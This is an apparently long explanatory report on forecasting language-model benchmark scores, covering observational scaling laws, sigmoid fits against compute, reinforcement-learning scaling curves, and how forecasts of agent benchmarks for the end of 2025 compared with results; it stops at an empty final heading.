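In the first equation, B_i is the model's score on benchmark i minus the average across all the models, and it is a weighted sum of the model's abilities. In the second, each ability increases linearly with the logarithm of training compute C. In the third, Y is the score on the task to be forecast, and σ is a sigmoid. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while γ, β and α are the same for every model. A forecaster who has a model's benchmark scores can work out its abilities from the first equation and its score on the new task from the third, without knowing its compute.

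The team used principal component analysis to find the abilities. This method identifies the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The team applied it to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and XWinograd (a multilingual relative of WinoGrande).

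The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

These percentages describe scores the team already had. They are not very surprising, because the models ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and over such a range larger models tend to do better on almost everything. A single component would probably explain much less of the variation among a few leading models of similar strength.

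### Llama-2-equivalent compute

The sum inside the sigmoid gives each model a single number, P, for the task being forecast. To make P easier to interpret, Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to reach the same value. For GSM8K, with the model answering directly instead of writing out its reasoning, their formula is:

P = 1.53·MMLU + 1.30·ARC + 1.22·HellaSwag + 0.75·WinoGrande + 0.16·TruthfulQA + 0.13·XWinograd + 1.92·HumanEval − 5.97

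The scores run from 0 to 1. GSM8K is missing because it is the target. For Llama 2 models, P = 1.09·log₁₀(C) − 4.77, with C in units of 10^21 FLOP.

Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B scored 0.62 on MMLU, 0.54 on ARC Challenge and 0.35 on HumanEval. Together with its other scores, these give a P of −1.98, which the sigmoid converts to a forecast of 12% on GSM8K. A Llama 2 model would need about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP to reach the same P, roughly twice what Qwen1.5-7B used. The table shows the same calculation for four other models.

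| Model | Compute used (10^23 FLOP) | Llama-2-equivalent compute (10^23 FLOP) | Forecast for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 3% |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 | 0.44 | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.7 | 3.6 | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 6.0 | 15% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 | 8.4 | 17% |

The estimated effective compute of BLOOM, a multilingual model, is about a ninth of the compute it used. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the estimate is 27 times the compute used. A single curve fitted to these models' scores and compute would be badly wrong for both. Phi-2 appears so efficient partly because its compute figure leaves out the compute that other models used to write its training text.

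A model's equivalent compute also depends on the task. Qwen1.5-7B's equivalent compute is 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^23 when it writes out its reasoning on GSM8K.

### Extrapolating to stronger models

The team's first kind of evidence is the backtest, in which they fitted the formulas to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the performance of 30 larger ones. The targets included four tasks from Wei's team's list of emergent abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. On all four, forecasts based on the three abilities had much smaller errors than forecasts based on compute. With data only from models that scored slightly above chance, the formulas often correctly predicted where scores would climb.

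This supports the explanation that some of the apparent jumps come from testing too few models. If a researcher tests five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve can rise from the lowest scores to the highest between two of them. Testing dozens of models from different families adds points in that gap.

The team made some of its choices after seeing how the tests behaved. With the usual compute cut-off, so many of the smaller models already did arithmetic almost perfectly that the forecasts were trivial. The team made the test harder by cutting the compute limit for those tasks to a quarter. It also chose three components partly because three worked best in most of its experiments. To check that the results did not depend on the cut-off, it varied the share of models held out from 60% to 5%. Three components predicted better than either compute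 or model size in seven of the eight comparisons on the emergent tasks. The forecast did not match the actual trend on another task from Wei's list, writing words in the phonetic alphabet.

The researchers also predicted how much two prompting techniques, both of which Google had used with Minerva, would help larger models on GSM8K. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In self-consistency, the most common of several answers is used, here out of five. The formulas correctly predicted that chain-of-thought prompting helps more as models get stronger, whereas self-consistency adds much less. On the average across the BBH reasoning tasks, however, compute alone gave reasonable forecasts, perhaps because averaging smooths out the quirks of single tasks. So using the abilities seems to improve forecasts most on narrow tasks.

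Repeating such an analysis for a new task takes little testing. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, although random selections of models did much worse.

### Agent scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2

The second kind of evidence comes from AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test models as agents on tasks that take many steps. For each, Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to the weaker models and held out the top 10%, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench and GPT-4 alone for AgentBoard. They could not forecast from training compute because the companies had not published it for these models. The forecasts from ordinary benchmarks were close, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above those used in the fit. The programming benchmark HumanEval had a large weight in both formulas, which suggests that programming skill matters for these tasks.

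One or two strong models whose scores were already public provide only limited evidence. The inputs were also less uniform than for the base models, because most of the scores for GPT-4 and Claude came from their developers, who may have tested them differently. In a further check on AgentBench, the team fitted the formula to 80% of the models, and its forecasts for the other 20% were somewhat too low.

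### The test on models released later

The third and strongest kind of evidence comes from formulas that the team preregistered in May 2024 and tested four months later. In July the team fixed a minor error that slightly changed some results, and perhaps some of the formulas. By 1 September it had collected 20 new base models from eight families, including Qwen2, Gemma 2, Yi-1.5, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1. The largest was Llama 3.1 405B, whose ARC Challenge score Meta had forecast from its own small models.

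Ruan and colleagues report that the forecasts for the four emergent tasks were accurate for the new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They call the GSM8K forecasts reasonable, but describe those for direct answers as "a bit off". The direct-answer forecasts still followed the general trend and were better than forecasts based on compute.

This test was harder for some tasks than for others. The next table shows the registered formulas' predictions for models at three levels of Llama-2-equivalent compute. Llama 2 70B is slightly below the middle level.

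| Task | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Unscrambling words | 11% | 47% | 87% |
| Questions in Persian | 2% | 19% | 70% |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 7% | 18% | 40% |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 19% | 64% | 93% |

The subtraction formula almost always predicts about 100% for a model much stronger than Llama 2 70B, and such a model was very likely to get nearly every sum right, so success on that task shows little. The forecasts for the Persian questions and for unscrambling words are more impressive, because the predicted scores still vary widely among strong models. A Llama 2 model at the fitting cut-off would score only about 2% on the Persian task, so the formula had to extend the curve from near its floor. The forecasts for direct answers on GSM8K were less accurate,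 and those scores are also in a range where a small error in the curve noticeably changes the predicted score.

The subtraction formula has another weakness that a test near 100% could not reveal. It gives XWinograd, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, a weight of 34.27. If a model improved by 3 points on that benchmark and stayed the same on the others, its subtraction forecast would rise from 50% to 74%. The third component accounts for little of the variation in scores, so the fit multiplies small differences by a large number. This does little harm while all the scores rise together, but it could badly mislead a forecaster about a specialized model.

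Observational scaling laws forecast a new model's performance from its other scores, so they cannot be used to predict when a capability will arrive. The forecast is therefore not comparable with those that developers made before training, even though Llama 3.1 405B used about 450 times as much compute as Llama 2 7B.

The second equation offers a partial way around this, but only within one family. It implies that a Llama 2 model would need about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the compute of Llama 2 70B, to answer half the Persian questions. Meta did not train such a model, and changed its recipe for Llama 3. (Pimpale and colleagues took another route, predicting a general ability score from the release date.)

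Four months was also a short time for methods to change, and several of the new models were direct successors of families in the original fit. All 20 were base models, so none had the post-training that produces reasoning models. The team had also registered formulas for the two agent benchmarks, but the later results in the paper concern the emergent tasks and the prompting techniques. The team examined GPQA, MATH and BBH too, which a popular leaderboard had since adopted, but it fitted new formulas and chose new cut-offs for them, so this was another backtest. The abilities again predicted performance better than compute did.

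### Models that have trained on the test task

Every forecast of this kind assumes that a benchmark score means the same thing for an old model as for a new one. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that. The researchers use "training on the test task" to mean training on data that resemble a benchmark's tasks, such as multiple-choice exam questions, but do not include the actual test questions. Developers do this openly, and the researchers do not consider it cheating.

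Researchers compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, about when developers began to describe training models on material similar to benchmark questions. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this practice, which shrank the gap to about half a point on each benchmark.

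The newer models' advantage depended heavily on the format of the questions. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, they had almost no advantage when the tester scored the likelihood of each answer's text. When the researchers rewrote the same questions so that the model had to choose a letter, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. On MMLU, their lead nearly vanished when the researchers switched from letter choices to scoring the answer text. Much of that lead therefore seems to come from skill at multiple-choice tests instead of greater knowledge. If the models had memorized test questions, changing the format should have mattered less.

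Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues related scores to compute, so any implication for observational laws is an inference. Suppose practice on multiple-choice questions with lettered options raises a model's MMLU score by 7 points and changes nothing else. The preregistered formula for GSM8K with written reasoning gives MMLU a weight of 5.03, so a forecast score of 50% would rise to 59%, and the model's equivalent compute would rise by about half. If the model had instead practiced on math problems, its GSM8K score would rise but its other scores would not, so the forecast would be too low.

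The method can tolerate some of this, because a developer who prepares a model for one benchmark often prepares it for the others too. The relationship between the scores then changes less than the scores do. But GSM8K had the largest gap between old and new models, and the preregistered forecasts for it were somewhat off. Practice on the task may have contributed to that error, though nobody has shown that it did. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the related problem of benchmark questions leaking into training data.

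Before the extra training, Qwen1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia at the same compute, but afterward all three followed nearly the same trend. In the second equation, part of a family's apparent efficiency at turning compute into ability may therefore be preparation for the tests.

Training every model on the same practice questions could help forecasters. In models from before November 2023, compute initially explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores, and 95% after training on 64,000 practice questions. Scores also began to rise above chance at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10^22. (Switching to the Brier score had removed other apparent jumps, but not the one on MMLU.) But the resulting curve describes models that have all had the same extra training, and a released model may have had more or less.

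### Forecasting a larger model in a known family

Two later projects try to forecast models that do not yet exist. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, keep the idea of a few shared skills but predict those skills from the number of parameters s and of training tokens t:

θ_k = α_k + b_k1·log s + b_k2·log t + b_k3·log s·log t

Here θ_k is the model's level of skill k. The starting level α_k differs between families, but the three slopes are the same for all, so results from one small model are enough to forecast the rest of its family. If a new family's 7-billion-parameter model is better at reasoning than expected from its size and training data, the formula adds the same amount to the forecast for a 70-billion-parameter model. A further step converts the skill levels into scores on 12 benchmarks. Unlike a formula that uses only total compute, this one can give different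 forecasts for a small model trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on little, even if both used the same compute.

The assumption about slopes is strong. Forecasters cannot tell from a single small model whether a developer's recipe improves faster with size than others do.

The team tested the method on 30 model families, leaving out one at a time. They predicted the performance of the omitted family's larger models using its smallest model and all the models from the other families. The average errors were usually lower than those of methods based on compute alone. On some benchmarks, a version that gave every family the same starting level did about as well, and it could make forecasts for a family without any data from it. In a separate example, the method predicted Llama 3 70B's HumanEval scores fairly well without using data from that model.

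These results are useful, but all the models already existed. Leaving out one family at a time is also easier than a backtest ordered by date, because the other families may include models released after the one left out, which a forecaster working in real time could not have used. Maia Polo and colleagues also note that the most flexible version of their curve may not extrapolate to models very different from those in the data.

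*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the earlier work, develops the idea further. Its data cover 285 models in 170 families, counting a model and its fine-tuned version as separate families. It treats each family's starting skills as draws from a common bell-shaped distribution. Estimates for a family with only one tested model can then use information from the other families, which matters because the average family has fewer than two models.

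The main benefit for forecasting is a prediction interval. The method repeatedly draws plausible values for the formula's constants, the family's skills and the random scatter in scores, then reports the range that contains most of the resulting forecasts. Ruan's team had also calculated 95% intervals, but only for models whose standard benchmark scores it already had. The newer intervals may be too narrow because the calculation assumes that families are independent, and Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version clearly are not.

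Cai and colleagues criticize the 2024 observational laws for using separate coefficients for each combination of model family and benchmark, which makes the coefficients hard to estimate. This objection is fair for forecasts made from compute one family at a time. It applies less to the forecasts Ruan's team preregistered, which use the same coefficients for every family to predict a new score from standard benchmark scores.

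The three projects do not agree on what the underlying abilities are. *Sloth* finds reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, while the 2025 framework uses four: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. The researchers chose the names in each case, and in *Sloth* the instruction-following skill no longer stands out clearly when the method looks for two or four skills instead of three. The abilities are probably best understood as convenient summaries of whichever benchmarks went into the analysis. (Item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams, starts from a similar assumption about people.)

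The 2025 framework also takes its evidence from existing leaderboards, where the researchers hold out some models and predict their scores. Its example families, Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5, all date from 2024. The 2024 paper registered formulas for future models, but neither successor describes doing so. The next, larger model in a family would be a natural test, since a forecaster could publish an interval for its score as soon as the smallest model came out.

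## Sigmoid fits of benchmark scores against compute

Forecasting a model's score from its training compute alone is simpler than using observational scaling laws. The forecaster collects released models, plots each one's score on a benchmark against the logarithm of its compute, and fits a sigmoid. David Owen took this approach in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). Ruan and colleagues point out that he pooled public models from different families even though they differ in efficiency.

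The fit is easier to follow after one change of scale. If y is the score, its log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)), and a sigmoid with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a·log₁₀(C) + b

Suppose models score 20% at 10^24 FLOP and 40% at 10^25. The log-odds of these scores are −1.39 and −0.41, a rise of 0.98. Another rise of 0.98 gives 0.58, so the forecast for 10^26 FLOP is 64%.

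Forecasters usually predict an average over many tasks more accurately than the score on a single task, as Gadre's team found when it predicted scores from loss. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports the same pattern when the horizontal axis is time spent learning in an environment instead of pretraining compute. Curves for single tasks were often jagged, while the average became smoother and closer to a sigmoid as the researchers included more tasks. They also worked out that the tasks need to have similar midpoints and improve at similar speeds for this to happen.

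An average of very different tasks can mislead forecasters. Suppose a benchmark has two equally weighted tasks, and the score on each follows a steep sigmoid, with one midpoint at 10^23 FLOP and the other at 10^27. If the slope is 4 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, the average score is 25% at 10^23, 49% at 10^24, 50% at 10^25, 75% at 10^27 and 99% at 10^28. A forecaster who had only the first three scores would probably conclude that the benchmark has a ceiling of 50%.

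### Scores near the floor

Log-odds also show why forecasts from very low scores are unstable. Suppose the best models score 1% at 10^23 FLOP and 2% at 10^24. Their log-odds are −4.60 and −3.89, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.70. At that rate, reaching a score of 50%, where the log-odds are zero, would take about 5.5 more orders of magnitude of compute. If the second model had scored 3% instead, its log-odds would be −3.48, each tenfold increase would add 1.12, and reaching 50% would take about 3.1 more orders of magnitude.

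The difference of one percentage point therefore changes the estimated compute needed for a score of 50% by a factor of about 270. If the compute of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the first forecast puts that score nearly eight years away and the second about four and a half. On a test of 200 questions, the difference between 2% and 3% is two questions, and a model whose true success rate is 2% could easily get either score by chance. More questions, or more attempts at each, would reduce this error but would not help if the sigmoid is the wrong curve.

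### An unknown ceiling

The opposite problem is that the curve's ceiling may be unknown, since faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. In the next example, two sigmoids with different ceilings pass through the same two scores, 10% at 10^23 FLOP and 20% at 10^24.

| Compute (FLOP) | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10% | 10% |
| 10^24 | 20% | 20% |
| 10^25 | 36% | 33% |
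| 10^26 | 56% | 45% |
| 10^27 | 74% | 53% |

A third model at 10^25 FLOP would hardly help forecasters tell which curve is right, because a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3 points at such scores. They can begin to distinguish the curves only when models approach the lower ceiling, after most of the rise is over. Forecasters can assume a ceiling of 100%, which is wrong for a faulty benchmark, or estimate the ceiling from the data, which adds another uncertain parameter to the fit.

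### A boundary for the best models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, estimates the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. This is more useful than a curve through the average model for predicting how good the best models will be. The main data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested thousands of open models in the same way. Most of these are post-trained versions of a much smaller number of base models, and the researchers assigned each version the pretraining compute of its base model.

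The fitted sigmoid had a variable floor and ceiling, and the fit minimized a penalty called the pinball loss. The penalty is 0.98 times a model's distance from the curve if the model scores above it, and 0.02 times the distance if it scores below. As a result, about 2% of models lie above the fitted curve.

The team chose the 98th percentile over the highest score because a single unusual model can set the highest score. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose name includes the word "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH. The next best versions of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The highest score also tends to rise as more people submit models, even if the models are no better on average.

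At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on both MATH Level 5 and MuSR (a set of multi-step reasoning problems), and 42% on GPQA.

To test whether such a boundary lasts, the team divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. It fitted the curve on each of the first three periods and checked it on the next. If the boundary still held, 98% of the new models should have scored below it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of 98% in every test. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more new models than expected scored above the boundary, especially in the first test.

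The two exceptions, MATH Level 5 and IFEval, are also the benchmarks on which post-training helps most. Base models scored far below the boundary for their compute on these two, but close to it on MMLU-Pro. Better post-training can therefore raise the boundary on MATH Level 5 and IFEval without any increase in the compute on the horizontal axis.

### What the rolling tests leave out

These were easy backtests. The team checked each curve only at compute levels found in both periods, to avoid extrapolation. The tests therefore show whether a known relationship between compute and scores lasts for another few months, but not whether the curve extends to larger models. Many of the new models also had familiar base models. In each of the four periods, at least 113 models used Llama 3 8B as their base.

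The coverage measure is also lenient toward boundaries that are too high. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so these boundaries can miss the 98% target by at most 2 points, while boundaries that are too low can miss it by much more. A flat line at a score of 100% would have a calibration error of exactly 2.0%, slightly better than the sigmoid's 2.2%.

The pinball loss penalizes that trick. If the average model scored 40%, the line at 100% would have a pinball loss of about 0.012. On the later periods, the sigmoid had a loss of 0.0049, about a fifth lower than the 0.0062 of a fitted constant, which ignores compute. A step function, with a separate constant for each range of compute, had a loss of 0.0050. These results are therefore better evidence that compute matters than that the relationship is a sigmoid. The shape of the relationship matters more when a forecaster extrapolates beyond the range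 of the data.

A fit that is stable from one quarter to the next may still shift over years. In a separate analysis, Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of their combined data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks. Part of that rise probably reflects more compute, since developers now train models of a given size on more text. But a forecaster with only the earliest models would have needed to know how much of the rise compute would explain.

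The first version of the leaderboard gives another reason for caution. The team divided it into four periods, and by the third, scores on all six benchmarks had stopped improving over time. Only MMLU scores still clearly improved with more compute.

### Models released after the leaderboard closed

The leaderboard closed on 13 March 2025. The team then tested roughly 2,000 open models that were not on it (the paper's counts vary). These models were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and included new families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. On five of the six benchmarks, nearly all the best new scores fell below the boundary fitted to the leaderboard. On MATH Level 5, several models from new families scored well above the boundary, mostly at high compute.

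This is a better test than the rolling ones because it covers a year of later releases and new base models. However, the paper emphasizes only that the boundary was not too low. A 98th-percentile boundary should have about 20 models in every 1,000 above it, so one that almost no model passes is probably too high. The researchers also ran the new tests themselves and do not describe registering the curves beforehand.

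For frontier models, including closed ones, scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose clearly with pretraining compute. The team found no relationship between compute and scores on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME, a high-school mathematics contest.

### Why reasoning models weaken the relationship

Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* gives a partly different result. On GPQA Diamond, models with more than 10^24 FLOP gain about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and on MATH Level 5 the gain is about 17 points, though with much more scatter. Newer models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, score higher than older ones with the same compute. Epoch has no compute estimates for many of the top scorers, including o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the trends leave them out and are a poor guide to what the best models will score.

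Adding reinforcement learning compute to the total would not solve the problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without example solutions, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. On a logarithmic axis, an extra 3.75% moves a model by 0.016 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about a quarter of a point on Epoch's MATH Level 5 trend. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's mathematics far more than that, so it needs a separate axis.

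Compute for reasoning training has also grown at a different rate from pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1 and released o3 only four months later. The tenfold increase almost certainly refers to compute for reasoning training. OpenAI has not published the figure for o1, so outsiders know only the ratio.

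The computation a model uses to answer questions further complicates these fits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplies that by another 10 to 20, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. The same pretrained model can therefore get a range of scores, depending on how long the tester lets it think. Epoch fits a sigmoid of score against compute and expresses a reasoning model's advantage as the extra compute that would have produced the same score. That estimate depends on the token budget and on the sigmoid, which shifts as developers improve pretraining.

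*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores comes from pretraining compute, release date and developer, and concludes that compute is still the main source of progress at the frontier. But the data on large proprietary models are sparse. The conclusion also may not hold for competition mathematics, because base models do nearly as well as post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro.

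### Sigmoids for reinforcement learning

Khatri's team put compute for reinforcement learning on the horizontal axis and asked whether the first part of a training run predicts the rest. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. After every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, R, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve:

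R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, rising from the starting pass rate R₀ towards a ceiling A. C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness.

In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the researchers fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours. In another run, on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, they fitted it to 16,000 of 45,000 GPU-hours (36%). They report that the later pass rates closely followed both curves, but they show this in a chart and give no numerical error for the end of either run. For the longest run, the fitted ceiling was 64.5% using the first half and 65.5% using the whole run. Three repetitions of a shorter run suggested that this estimate could vary by about 2 points by chance.

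The forecast for the longest run was easier than one would expect from the number of GPU-hours. With the published values of C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain at the halfway point and would reach 98% by the end. The fitted curve therefore rises by at most 3 points in the second half, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about that much. The forecast for Scout was harder because, by the same calculation, that model went from 90% to 98% of its eventual gain, a rise of up to 6 points.

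Still, the choice of curve strongly affected the estimated ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same half of the longest run, they got a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the sigmoid's remained at 64.5%. They searched for the sigmoid's ceiling only between 45% and 80%, so they could not have got 100%. But 64.5% is well inside that range, so the limits probably did not determine the result.

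Ceilings depended on the recipe as well as the problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61% to 64.5%, although progress was slower at first. A forecaster who extrapolates from one recipe will underestimate what developers can achieve with a better one. Some recipes followed a sigmoid only briefly. The one based on DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers claim predictability only for stable recipes.

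These pass rates are for held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri's team also found that scores on the 2024 AIME rose with compute, but its forecasts are for the held-out problems. The method is therefore similar to forecasting pretraining loss, which also measures performance on data like that used in training.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting scores on separate benchmarks. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They tried both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which, unlike the sigmoid, has no ceiling.

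The mathematics benchmarks and the average over all benchmarks followed the forecasts well. Forecasts for programming and planning were less reliable, and individual benchmarks were less stable than the average. So a sigmoid fitted to reinforcement learning seems to forecast performance on tasks close to the training problems better than it forecasts other abilities.

The straight line and the sigmoid were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. After that, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of the model trained on both subjects levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted them better on several benchmarks, while the straight line overestimated them by a growing margin. At step 200, Cheng and colleagues could not have told from the quality of the fits which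 curve would better predict each model's later scores.

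## Three agent benchmarks forecast for the start of 2026

Around the start of 2025, a team of researchers and several hundred survey respondents forecast scores on the same three benchmarks for nearly the same date. All three benchmarks test agents that run commands, read the output and edit files. The researchers, Pimpale and colleagues, made their forecasts with a formula whose only input is a date and published them in February 2025. Both sets of forecasts can now be compared with the best scores at the end of 2025.

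SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agent changes the code, and automatic tests decide whether the change works. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, which took the fastest human teams between 2 minutes and 25 hours each. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organization METR, consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program run faster. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so an agent that beats the reference scores more than 1.

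### From release date to rating to score

Pimpale's team compared six ways of forecasting a benchmark score. Four were two-step forecasts that used an intermediate measure, either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal component of its benchmark scores, as in observational scaling laws. The table gives each method's typical error, on a scale of 0 to 1, in the backtest on 38 models.

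| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from release date through the principal component worked best, but the team used the Arena rating because almost every frontier model had one, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component. Ratings also have no maximum, whereas the component stops rising once models reach the maximum scores on its underlying benchmarks. But a rating only measures a model's strength relative to the others in the pool, so a rating forecast for 2026 is relative to the models of early 2025.

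The team fitted the straight line from release date to rating using only models that had a higher rating than any earlier one, and fitted the sigmoid from rating to score using all the models it had tested. Two of those models illustrate the calculation. GPT-3.5, which the team dated to March 2022, had a rating of 1,106 and solved 5% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a rating of 1,335 and solved 34%. A line through the two ratings rises by 83 points a year and reaches 1,421 at the start of 2026. The log-odds of the scores rise from −2.94 to −0.65 over 229 rating points, so another 86 points would bring them to 0.21, or a score of 55%. The team's own fit gave 54%.

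That forecast is for agents with low elicitation. The team ran 17 models with the same simple setup. Each model had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and its run ended after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards, which raised the SWE-bench forecast to 87%. Their Cybench forecasts were 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high. For RE-Bench they had only METR's scores for eight models, obtained without much elicitation, and they forecast a score of 0.73.

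Nobody appears to have published scores for late-2025 models on the team's simple setup, so the forecasts of 54% and 55% remain unchecked. The record scores can't be used instead, because they usually come from setups tuned to the benchmark.

### The AI Digest survey

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe the survey in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents saw the best score so far on each benchmark and predicted the best score by 31 December 2025. The group's forecast is the median of the individual forecasts.

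The organizers recruited people through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers took part, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that some of their followers may have too. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The group therefore expected unusually fast AI progress, and its results are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general would have predicted.

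### Forecasts and results

The survey also covered OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a computer desktop, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The table's starting scores were the ones known when the survey opened. The last three columns show how far each forecast missed, in points for every benchmark except RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Start | Formula | Survey | End of 2025 | No-change miss | Formula miss | Survey miss |
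|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | 25.9 too low | 6.1 too high | 7.1 too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% | 47 too low | 16 too low | 20 too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.53 too low | 0.40 too low | 0.03 too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 too low | – | 12.6 too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% | 38.7 too low | – | 0.7 too low |

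Both the formula and the survey did much better than a forecast of no change. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the survey missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change missed by 40, so the survey removed about three-quarters of the error. Forecasters in the 2021 contest, also predicting about a year ahead, removed little more than a quarter of the no-change error on MATH and MMLU. The benchmarks and the forecasters were different, but this is still a large improvement on the earlier record.

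For OSWorld, the survey's materials included enough past scores to compare the forecast with a baseline that is harder to beat than no change. The best score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of that year. A straight line through those two scores reaches 43% a year later, and a line through their log-odds reaches 54%. The survey's forecast of 60% was closer to the result than either extrapolation.

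The forecasters' ranges were also about the right width overall. Between 127 and 149 people per benchmark gave an 80% interval, and on average 81% of those intervals contained the result. Coverage was lowest on Cybench, at 70%, and highest on SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. These figures rest on only five results, all from the same year, so they can't show whether the same people would be well calibrated if progress suddenly sped up or stalled.

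### What o3 changed

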